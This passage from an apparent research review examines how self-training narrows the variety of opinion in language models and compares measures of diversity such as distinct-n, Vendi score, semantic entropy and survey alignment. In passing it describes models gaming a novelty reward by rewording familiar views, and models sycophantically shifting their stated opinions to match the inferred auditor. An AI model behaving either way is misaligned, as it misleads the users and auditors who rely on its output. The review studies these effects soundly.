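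Something similar happened in actual training. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on its own answers, which another model had ranked for helpfulness, and the answers grew longer from round to round. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth. By the same reasoning, a rule about word overlap would do little to reduce a bias in stance.

Amplification is less certain in real training than the theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that every generation starts with the same prior, as when each round restarts from the original model. Roe and colleagues found that this was the version of preference training in which traits mostly did not grow.

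Guo and colleagues tested the cultural-evolution account by training models rather than prompting them. They had two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, write 50,000 passages per round for ten rounds, and in each round they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the latest batch. In the unfiltered Llama runs, the rarest quarter of 50 grammatical constructions kept 32% of their original variety, measured as entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context or the speaker's intent, such as rhetorical questions, lasted about four rounds on average, compared with about nine for basic sentence patterns.

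Chance loss would also remove rare forms first, so the change in how closely sentence structure tracked meaning is more distinctive. The score for this rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third round and then fell to 0.31, whereas ordinary model collapse predicts only a decline. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made no clear difference (the final score was 0.33), but keeping the 70% that did best on tests of comprehension, consistency and summarising held the score at 0.48. These results all concern grammar, so they support a narrowing of views only by analogy.

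### Rewards for new wording

A model trained with a novelty reward, such as R-Zero's penalty for repetition, learns to increase that reward. It can do so by saying something new or by saying the same thing in new words, and rewording is often easier.

Suppose restatements of a familiar view and arguments for an unfamiliar one both get perfect novelty scores, but a quality check passes 90% of the restatements and only 70% of the arguments. If each kind of text grows in proportion to its pass rate, an even mix becomes more than 92% restatements after ten rounds, while the novelty score stays perfect. A plain filter has a milder effect of the same kind, because the next model trains only on texts that pass.

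For opinions this is a prediction, not a finding. Its closest support is the masked repetition that Li and colleagues found in mathematics self-play.

### When views should stay varied

The loss of views by chance is negligible when samples are large. With 50 answers per generation, expected disagreement halves in about 34 generations, and with 10,000 it takes about 6,900. But the relevant sample is only the texts that bear on the question, and a corpus of a billion tokens may contain only a handful about a local planning dispute. Xu and colleagues show that samples must grow faster than linearly to keep random errors from building up without limit. That matters less for a loop of ten generations than for one that runs indefinitely.

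Increasing the sample size, N, does not reduce the narrowing caused by unequal selection, because N does not appear in the selection formula. Selection stops narrowing views when it is neutral between them or favours whichever is rarer.

Keeping old data has the same limitation. An earlier result showed that when a bell curve is fitted to accumulated data, with 50 samples added each round and none discarded, the variance settles on average at about 97% of its starting value. Building on this, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each round adds only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance still shrinks to zero, quickly at first and then slowly. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) reports that political bias in GPT-2 kept growing even when measures such as keeping old data reduced model collapse.

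Fresh human text helps with both problems, but in different ways. How well it limits chance loss depends on the number of human texts. Gilestro shows that if m human texts join each generation and remain a minority, diversity settles at roughly 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in human text. One human text per generation preserves about two thirds of that diversity and ten preserve about 95%, regardless of the number of generated texts.

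How well human texts counter unequal selection depends on their share of the training data. Suppose a quality check favours "for" texts by 1.2 to 1, and human texts, 60% of which are "for", bypass it. If human texts make up half of the training data, the model settles at 64% "for". At a tenth of the data it settles at 82%, and at a hundredth at 98%. Ten human answers among a thousand would therefore nearly stop views from being lost by chance but would barely slow selection.

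Preserving very rare views takes far more human text. Gilestro calculates that 10,000 human texts per generation have only a 63% chance of including a view that appears in one text in 10,000. The texts also have to be on the right subject. In a simulation with ten topics, using all the real data on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading it across all ten preserved 7%.

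## Which measures detect sameness of meaning?

To detect a loss of views, a developer first has to recognise when two differently worded texts mean the same thing. The most common measures of variety don't attempt this, because they only count words:

- type-token ratio = different words / all words
- distinct-n = different n-word sequences / all n-word sequences
- Self-BLEU = average BLEU score of each text against the others
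- compression ratio = size after compression / size before

The first two measures are high when text is varied. Self-BLEU is high when texts overlap, so some researchers report 1 minus the score. The compression ratio measures how much a program such as gzip shrinks the text. Repetitive text shrinks more because gzip saves space on repeated strings. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that this quick calculation captures much the same information as slower comparisons of word sequences. It recommends reporting the compression ratio alongside Self-BLEU and the repetition of long sequences.

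Length distorts these scores. A long text has to reuse words, so its type-token ratio falls even if the writer has a large vocabulary. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, therefore cut texts to a fixed length before scoring them. *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of rewriting articles as training data, drops rewrites shorter than 100 words and cuts the rest to 100.

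Even at equal lengths, the scores can miss obvious repetition. Consider four invented texts:

1. Ban cars from city centres
2. Keep automobiles out of downtown
3. Let motorists use all roads
4. Drivers should have access to every street

All 22 words in the set are different, so the type-token ratio and distinct-2 are both 1, the maximum, and Self-BLEU is 0. Yet the set contains just two opinions, each stated twice.

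### Comparing meanings

The simplest remedy is to score the similarity of every pair of texts and take the average. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, turn any similarity score into a diversity score this way. For n texts,

diversity = −(sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Many researchers use 1 minus the average instead, which ranks sets in the same order. With embeddings, the similarity is usually the cosine. An ideal similarity score would give 1 to pairs of texts with the same meaning and 0 to all other pairs. Two of the six pairs above would then score 1, so the diversity would be 2/3 instead of the 1 that word overlap gives.

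Friedman and Dieng (2022) object in *The Vendi Score* that average dissimilarity becomes less sensitive as variety grows. In a large sample divided equally among unrelated kinds, it is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling adds half as much as the last.

Another approach sorts answers into groups and counts the groups. In *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), distinct_k is the number of groups among k answers to one prompt. Two answers belong together unless a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Retelling a story with new character names, for example, doesn't count as a new answer. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs decides whether two answers belong together. It matched human labels on 79 of 100 further pairs.

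Errors at that rate add up, because sorting ten answers takes many comparisons. Suppose the classifier errs independently in 20% of comparisons, whether or not the two answers mean the same thing. Ten equivalent answers would then form about two groups on average, and ten different ones about five and a half. The measure could still detect a large fall in variety, but its average scores would range from about 2 to 5.5 instead of from 1 to 10.

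Counting groups ignores their sizes, which semantic entropy takes into account. Researchers devised it to estimate how uncertain a model is about an answer. As *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) sets out, they sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and calculate the entropy of the groups. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, a simple version given in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) is

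semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

The four texts above form two equal groups, which gives 1 bit with logarithms to base 2.

Two answers usually count as equivalent if a second model judges that each implies the other. This test can separate a view from its negation, but it is strict. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two correct descriptions of mammals fail the test because one adds "like humans and dogs". The test also puts two arguments for the same car ban in different groups if one cites cleaner air and the other cites quieter streets. Semantic entropy could therefore rise even after a model has come to argue only one side, if it keeps finding new arguments for that side.

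### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's own measure avoids sorting texts into groups. It starts with a table K that holds the similarity of every text to every other, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1. Each eigenvalue can be read roughly as the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

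Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The result is an effective number of different texts, from 1 if all are identical to n if none are at all alike. For the four texts about cars, it depends on what K records:

| Similarity used | Rows of K | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |
| Ideal meaning | 1100, 1100, 0011, 0011 | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |

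A Vendi score depends on the similarity function used to compute it, so a report that gives the score without naming the function is incomplete. If the function measures only word overlap, the score can be as poor at detecting sameness of meaning as distinct-n.

### Do the measures match human judgement?

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) credits Tevet and Berant with the first systematic test. They asked crowdworkers to write five different responses to a prompt, then pick one and rephrase it five times. The wording varies in both sets, but a good measure of content should score the first set higher. The table shows how often sets could be classified correctly from each measure's score, using the best possible cut-off. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

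| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completing a three-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Average similarity of Sentence-BERT embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings of diversity | 95% | 81% | 89% |

A second test varied the sampling temperature of a language model. Distinct-n scores correlated more strongly with temperature (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.91) than human ratings did (0.69 to 0.81). Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes form and affects content less. A developer who raised the temperature to restore variety and then checked with distinct-n would probably see a better score even if the outputs contained no new ideas.

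The embedding result has held up on a larger benchmark built by the same method, with a caveat. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) used this benchmark to test a new measure, which scores how hard each response is for a language model to predict from the others, weighted by how plausible the responses are. On the prompt-completion task, where the new measure did best, it reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for Sentence-BERT. But they found that the rephrased responses in part of the benchmark tended to be unusually dramatic, so the two types of set differ in more than diversity. They also doubt that agreement with NoveltyBench's classifier validates a measure, since it may show only that two models agree.

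Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures against constructed data instead of human ratings. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with known differences in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across topics, or how unrelated the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Graph Entropy, calculated from a network of embeddings, had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, and the Vendi score had 0.77. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did so much worse that they advise against it, although its results varied with the embedding model.

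This is good evidence about topics but weak evidence about opinions, because a thousand answers to "Should cities ban private cars?" all have the same topic, whatever opinions they express.

### Richness and evenness

Measures can also disagree because they count different things. Richness is the number of kinds present, and evenness is how equal their shares are. Rényi entropy, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, covers both with one adjustable number, the order α. If p is the share of each kind, then

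H_α = log₂(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

Order 0 counts the kinds and ignores their shares. Order 1, defined as a limit, is ordinary Shannon entropy. Order 2, called collision entropy, depends on the chance that two random draws are of the same kind. Order infinity depends only on the largest share. Raising 2 to the power H_α converts each entropy into an effective number of kinds.

Suppose that in 100 answers, model A gives one position 85 times and three others 5 times each, while model B gives two positions 50 times each.

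| Order | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 2 |
| Infinity | 1.18 | 2 |

Model A is more varied at order 0 and less varied at the other orders. Neither ranking is wrong. The Vendi score also requires choosing an order, since *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to other orders.

In *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026), richness fell during self-training while evenness rose. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output for nine generations. With an unmodified sampler at temperature 1, the final model used 24% fewer different words than the original in samples of 13,000 words. Yet its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher, because function words had become less dominant. For example, the share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8% in somewhat longer samples.

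Srivastava then varied the temperature of the training samples. As it rose, the measures switched from showing a loss of diversity to showing a gain at different temperatures: 0.93 for order infinity, 0.96 for order 2, 1.00 for order 1 and 1.04 for order 0. Between 0.93 and 1.04, researchers could report either a gain or a loss from the same texts, depending on which order they used.

Sample size could reverse the result too. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the ninth-generation model used more different words than the original, and it used fewer in all five runs only in samples of at least 8,000 words. Distinct-2, distinct-3 and Self-BLEU barely changed at temperature 1, even though the model's perplexity on a novel it had not trained on had become 3.8 times worse. The split between richness and evenness doesn't prove damage either, since training on human text could produce it while perplexity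 improved.

These are counts of words, but the same arithmetic applies to opinions. The chance of disagreement, used earlier for stances, is an order-2 measure, so rare views barely affect it. If a model's answers are split 50%, 49% and 1% among three stances and the 1% shifts to the second stance, the chance of disagreement falls only from 0.51 to 0.50, while the number of stances falls from three to two. An auditor needs both figures and a sample large enough to contain the rare stance.

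### Where embeddings mislead

Most meaning-based measures in use rely on embeddings, which can place a claim very close to its negation, as in Cao's headline test. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, found the same problem with political opinions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 875 human-written statements in two ways, once with the opposite stance in similar words and once with the same stance in new words. The best of four standard embedding models placed the same-stance version closer to the original 48% of the time, which is about chance. Two of the others did so only 6% and 8% of the time.

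Blair and colleagues designed those triplets to be hard. On real votes from online deliberations, the same models picked a participant's preferred statement 58 to 65% of the time, apparently because people who agree often use similar words. Pressure for new wording in self-training could weaken that link between agreement and similar wording.

Some embeddings reflect stance, but a larger difference in wording outweighs it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best encoder set-ups ranked the paraphrase closer to the original than the reversal in about 79 to 90% of comparisons. When the reversals kept most of the words and the paraphrases kept few, as is usual in ordinary writing, every encoder ranked nearly all the reversals closer. The test used only ten starting sentences for each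 of two tasks.

A diversity score built on such embeddings will understate the loss of one side of a debate. Suppose an embedding model gives pairs of the four texts about cars a similarity of 0.9 when they agree and 0.8 when they disagree. The Vendi score of the four texts is then 1.64. If two new supporting texts replace the two opposing ones, all similarities become 0.9 and the score falls to 1.42. With an ideal measure of meaning, it would have fallen from 2 to 1.

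If later generations of a model write about more subjects, embedding diversity rises even when every text takes the same side, which can completely hide a narrowing of values. Comparing only answers to the same prompt removes most of this effect.

Length and subject also affect how similar texts appear, so a raw similarity score means little by itself. Davydov and colleagues, in their work on novelty, divide each score by the median score for human writing of the same kind, cut into pieces of the same length. A result of 1 then means that the model's text is as close to the training corpus as comparable human text. The same correction makes sense for diversity, but researchers can disagree about which human texts are comparable, as they have over the Artificial Hivemind study of similarity between models' answers.

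### Reading the measures for opinions

The table shows how each measure would probably change if opponents of a car ban no longer appeared in a model's answers, or if only the tone became uniform. It assumes the same prompts, lengths and sample sizes throughout.

| Measure | Reworded support replaces the opponents | New arguments for the ban replace the opponents | Tone becomes uniform, views unchanged |
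|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio, distinct-n, Self-BLEU, compression | little change | little change | changes if the tone brings stock phrases |
| Average embedding similarity | shows a small loss | may show a gain | depends on the embedding model |
| NoveltyBench groups | fall | may rise | little change, by design |
| Semantic entropy | falls | may rise | little change |
| Vendi score with embeddings | falls slightly | may rise | depends on the embedding model |

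The middle column is the hardest case because, as with filters that compare meanings, different arguments for one side count as real variety.

The Vendi score can handle this case if K records only stance, with 1 for two texts that take the same stance and 0 otherwise. The score then equals the exponential of the entropy of the stance shares. For the traffic-fee figures given earlier, it would fall from 2.8 effective stances in the starting model to 1.8 after narrowing. However, a person or classifier must first label each text's stance.

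## How can variety of opinion, moral stance and character be measured?

Shannon entropy and the effective number of kinds, introduced above for words and meanings, can also measure variety of opinion. Stance entropy and the number of effective stances apply these measures to the share of answers that take each stance.

A model that supports a car ban in nine answers out of ten and opposes it in one has a stance entropy of 0.47 bits, or 1.38 effective stances. An even split would give 1 bit of entropy, or 2 effective stances.

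Entropy takes no account of which side is ahead, so comparing a model with a human population also requires a distance. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It averages two sets of shares, P and Q, into a mixture M, and compares the entropy H of the mixture with that of its ingredients:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

Averaging a 9-to-1 split with an even one gives a 7-to-3 split, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Subtracting the mean entropy of the two original splits, 0.47 and 1 bits, leaves a divergence of 0.15 bits. The divergence is 0 when the two sides have identical shares of each stance and 1 when they have no stance in common.

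| Model's answers (for : against) | Stance entropy | Effective stances | JSD from an evenly split public | JSD from a public split 9 : 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 : 9 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

If the public is split 9 to 1, a model that moves from the first row to the second loses more than half of its entropy but then matches the public exactly. A developer who tracked only the distance between the model's answers and the public's would see this as an improvement.

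### Which answers to collect

The most direct way to measure how much a model's answers vary is to ask it the same question repeatedly. Ten answers are too few, because a model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a 35% chance of giving only the majority answer. With fifty answers, the chance is 0.5%. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) recommends dozens of samples. Several of the earlier studies it lists took a single answer or used greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token. Greedy decoding makes repeated answers to the same prompt identical, so their entropy is zero even if the model's answers vary in ordinary use.

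Pooling answers from several models measures something else. If each model supplies the same number of answers, then

entropy of the pool = average entropy within the models + JSD between the models

If one model always supports the ban and another always opposes it, their pooled answers have 1 bit of entropy, all of it between the models. The pooled answers also have 1 bit if each model supports the ban half the time and opposes it half the time, but all of that entropy is within the models. In the first case, someone who uses only one of the models never sees the opposing view.

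A model's answers to different questions can also be correlated. Suppose a model is evenly split between a progressive and a conservative answer on each of ten questions. A full set of answers has 10 bits of entropy if the answers are independent, but only 1 bit if every conversation is wholly progressive or wholly conservative. An audit that measures each question separately would give the same result in both cases.

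Libovický looked for such bundles of correlated opinions in four small models, using 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Each conversation was treated as one respondent. A Mistral model came closest to American opinion on individual questions. But its answers were more tightly correlated than people's are (2.80 on a summary measure, compared with about 1.66 for people), and its pattern of correlations differed more from the American pattern than any two of the six national populations differed from each other.

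A model may also be able to argue for views it rarely expresses by default. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, mapped this range for 27 models with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. They had each model write essays on the statements, first without a role and then in eight extreme political roles. Another model rated each essay's stance, and the resulting positions marked out an area of the compass.

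The area ranged from 0.3% of the compass for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 had similar default positions near the centre, but GPT-4 covered 45.1% of the compass and DeepSeek-V2 only 5.6%. The area shows which positions a model will take on request, not how often it takes those positions unprompted. In a self-training loop, the default answers matter more for the next generation of the model, unless the developer's prompts assign roles.

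Asking models to answer as members of demographic groups is a less reliable way to explore the range. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) had three leading models do this for groups in the United States and Canada. Their answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models flatten or reverse differences in attitude between groups, while Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that they tend to exaggerate them. Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic.

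### Comparing models with survey respondents

Much of this work goes back to two datasets from 2023. One is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer letter, excluded refusals and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

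Santurkar and colleagues needed a distance that respects the order of the options, so they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the shares of answers would have to move along the scale. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" gets an alignment score of 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" gets 0. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would treat both models as equally wrong. However, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only about 40% of the questions resemble graded scales, and therefore also gives an average of the two kinds of distance.

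GlobalOpinionQA covers more countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built it from 2,556 questions in Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They score the similarity between a model's answers and a country's as 1 minus the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With logarithms to base 2, a model that splits 9 to 1 between two answers would score 0.62 against an evenly split country. Without the square root, it would score 0.85, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

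One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If all other answers count as one option, the entropy is 0.10 bits for the model and 0.98 for Americans.

Telling the model to answer as someone from a given country shifted its answers but did not reproduce the spread of opinion in that country. When told to answer as someone from Russia, it gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, up from 0.8% by default. About 31% of Russians chose that answer.

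Researchers still use both datasets. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests models on 2,088 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions and on VITAL, a subset about health and the environment. *AlignSurvey* (2025) scores models against several social surveys. Newer benchmarks judge free text instead of multiple-choice answers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two of them: OvertonBench, which measures how well answers cover the viewpoints people hold, and PluralEval, which compares answers with clusters of opinions from real crowd discussions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the basic quantities:

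coverage = human views the model presents / all human views

validity = human views the model presents / all views the model presents

Suppose people hold six views on a car ban, and an answer presents four views, three of which are among the six. Its coverage is 3/6, or 1/2, and its validity is 3/4. Coverage can reflect several views within a single answer, but stance entropy cannot. If a model argues both sides in every answer, all its answers get the same label and its stance entropy is zero.

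Coverage scores depend heavily on the instructions to the judge. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that OvertonBench's original judge estimates whether one user would feel that the whole answer represents their view. This often favours one-sided answers, so the paper changed the instructions to reward answers that include the user's view among others.

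Measuring a model's variety of opinion requires sampling its answers, rather than asking it to estimate how public opinion divides. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that the percentages a model states match the shape of human opinion, while its token probabilities reflect what it would answer itself and tend to concentrate on one or two options. A self-trained model might therefore still describe public disagreement accurately after its own answers had become unanimous.

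The human survey data used for comparison could also become less reliable. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that people may publish model-written survey answers as if they came from humans. The reference data would then contain model output, and models would appear closer to people without having changed.

### Moral verdicts and moral reasons

Some moral questionnaires ask about general principles. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham and colleagues published in 2011, people rate 30 items about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The result is usually a profile of average scores, which can hide the spread of answers. A model that rates loyalty 3 every time has the same average as one that alternates between 1 and 5. Libovický lists three studies that gave the questionnaire to language models, and two of them appear to have taken only one answer per question,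 which is enough for a rough profile but not for measuring spread.

Moral stance can also be measured with dilemmas, which require a decision. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare. MoralChoice, a 2023 dataset by Nino Scherrer and colleagues for testing language models, has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better and 680 in which neither is. This division is useful because a fall in the entropy of a model's answers matters on the ambiguous scenarios, but is no cause for concern when every answer agrees that a driver should stop for a pedestrian.

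ValuePrism, a dataset that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers the reasons behind such decisions. It links about 31,000 situations written by people to 218,000 relevant values, rights and duties. A model trained on it predicts whether a given value supports or opposes an action.

An auditor could use a taxonomy like this to calculate a second entropy, over the considerations that answers cite. Suppose ten answers all approve of a lie to spare a friend's feelings, with five appealing to kindness and five to loyalty. The entropy is 0 bits for the verdicts and 1 bit for the reasons. If five answers approved and five disapproved, all arguing only from harm, the figures would be reversed. Normative diversity includes both verdicts and reasons, so an auditor needs both figures to track it.

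ValuePrism is limited as a measure of variety because GPT-4 wrote its values, rights and duties. A consideration that GPT-4 tends to overlook may therefore be missing from ValuePrism as well as from a model's answers.

### What news recommendation offers

Researchers who study news recommendation have dealt with a similar problem, since a list of articles can cover many topics and still favour one political side. Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five measures of normative diversity in 2021. In 2022 they put them into a common framework called RADio, which compares distributions with a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that gives more weight to articles near the top of a list:

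- **Calibration** compares the recommendations with what the user has read before.
- **Fragmentation** compares the recommendations that different users receive.
- **Activation** compares the emotional intensity of the recommended articles with that of all available articles.
- **Representation** does the same for political viewpoints.
- **Alternative voices** does it for the presence of people from minority and majority groups.

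Representation is the easiest measure to adapt. Instead of comparing recommended articles with the available ones, it would compare a model's stances with those of a human population. Activation would measure how emotionally charged the model's tone is. Fragmentation would measure whether different users get different opinions from the same model. Calibration has no obvious counterpart in a self-training loop, because the loop has no reader whose history could be compared with the output.

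Giving early items extra weight could also be useful for long answers. Suppose an answer lists three arguments for a car ban and then three against. If the nth argument gets a weight of 1/n, the arguments for the ban get about 75% of the total weight.

RADio sets no universal target for divergence. The desirable amount depends on what an editor thinks news should do in a democracy, and a developer would have to make a similar choice for a model.

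### Traits, vectors and style

The usual way to measure character is to have a judge model score each answer for a named trait, as Roe and colleagues did on a scale of 0 to 100. Another way is to give the model a personality questionnaire. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave models a questionnaire about the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) while training them on harmless material such as mathematics problems. Agreement with Dark Triad statements generally rose with the amount of training. The increase was clear for SFT and DPO at 400,000 tokens or more, but two methods with extra constraints produced no significant change.

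Average scores like these can reveal amplification but not narrowing, so an auditor also needs the standard deviation of the scores.

Persona vectors measure a trait inside the network. Runjin Chen and colleagues described the method in 2025. They instruct a model to display a trait and then to avoid it, and record its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. Subtracting the averages gives a direction:

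persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The further a new answer's activations lie along this direction, the more strongly the model is probably showing the trait. Chen and colleagues found that movement along the direction during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in a judge's trait scores. This makes the method attractive for tracking one model through several generations. However, someone has to name the trait in advance, and a direction found in one network can't be applied directly to a network with a different design.

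Authorship classifiers can detect writing habits that researchers haven't thought to look for. In 2025, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained one to tell which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But accuracy is hard to interpret as a measure of variety, because different losses of variety can move it in opposite directions. It would fall towards 20% if the chatbots came to write alike, but would probably rise if each chatbot's own style became more uniform while remaining distinct from the others.

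### Do the answers reflect the model or the test?

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed that models' answers depend heavily on the format of the question. The Political Compass Test offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option, and in 10 of the 12 earlier studies they found, researchers had pressed models to choose one. Without that pressure, even the most compliant of the ten models they tested did not settle on one option about a quarter of the time, and several almost never did.

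They then compared forced choices with free text, such as blog posts, in which two models had to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text, and a Mistral model did the same on 23. No statement changed in the other direction. Acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever the question states, may partly explain this. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives this bias as a reason for also testing open answers. Pairing each statement with its opposite would help to expose the bias, since a model that agrees with both has not revealed a stance.

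Small changes of wording also affected the answers when Röttger and colleagues asked for opinions in ten near-identical ways. For 23 of 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another, and Mistral did so for 14. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, so the differences came from the prompts rather than from random sampling. Auditors who used different paraphrases for each generation could mistake such differences for a change in the model. The order of the answer options can have a similar effect, so it should also stay the same or vary in the same way each time.

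*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large-scale comparison, while acknowledging that it misses the richness of open-ended views. This is a reasonable argument for using the test to track a model across generations, since a biased test can still detect change if its bias is constant. However, self-training might alter the bias, for example by making a model more willing to pick an option.

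Later work has moved towards realistic tasks. *MillStone* (2025) mentions a study that built 2.49 million open-ended prompts from issues and templates found in real chats. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared two Swiss tests, a policy questionnaire and a set of 48 real referendums on which nine leading models voted. Models leaned left on the questionnaire, but this did not predict the referendum votes. Two of the nine voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. The same model can therefore appear partisan on one test and merely averse to change on another.

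A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. By default, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", the figure fell to 14–43%. An audit with a single neutral prompt would miss this variety between users. If self-training made a model less sycophantic, an audit that varied the user's identity might record a loss of variety even though the default answers hadn't changed.

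Refusals can make a model's opinions seem more varied when it is expressing fewer of them. Suppose a model that was evenly split between two sides begins to refuse half of all requests, and its remaining answers stay evenly split. If the auditor labels refusals "undecided", stance entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.5. If the auditor drops them, it stays at 1 bit. Neither figure shows that the model now gives readers an opinion half as often, so the refusal rate needs to be reported separately.

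Refusals and two-sided answers also need different labels. Röttger and colleagues examined 100 answers in which models had not picked an option. In 63% the model argued both sides, in 22% it argued one, and in 6% it refused to answer. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) score whether models treat left- and right-wing topics alike. A model that hedges on everything looks perfectly balanced on this measure, so they also score how much each answer helps the user.

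Free text needs a judge to label it, and the judge may be biased. Phan and colleagues note that models differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias, and therefore used different models as judges in training and evaluation. This precaution matters even more in a loop where a judge selects the training data, because a model trained on one judge's selections will probably also score well when the same judge audits it.

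Even unbiased mistakes by a judge can hide narrowing. If every answer supports a car ban but the judge misclassifies a tenth of them as opposing it, the measured split is 9 to 1, with 0.47 bits of entropy instead of zero. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's judge agreed with human labels about 90% of the time when the choice was reduced to two categories. The classifier that Röttger and colleagues used was right on at least 99% of a hand-labelled sample, which would reduce the false entropy to 0.08 bits or less.

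## How uniform is model-written text before any loop begins?

The first round of self-training starts from text the model writes on its own. If nearly all of its answers to a question already make the same point, the loop has little variety to lose. Most research on this uniformity covers creative requests and factual topics, and less of it covers opinions.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from logs of real chatbot conversations. Such requests, for example one for a social media page's motto, have many good answers. They gave 100 of the requests to more than 70 models, reporting 25 in detail, and sampled 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1. They computed an embedding for every answer and averaged the cosine similarity of all pairs.

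For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A sampling method meant to increase variety, run at temperature 2, reduced the most extreme repetition, but most of the similarity remained.

Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had a similarity of 0.81, and their blurbs for a line of phone cases shared whole phrases. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto, though this is less surprising because they are closely related.

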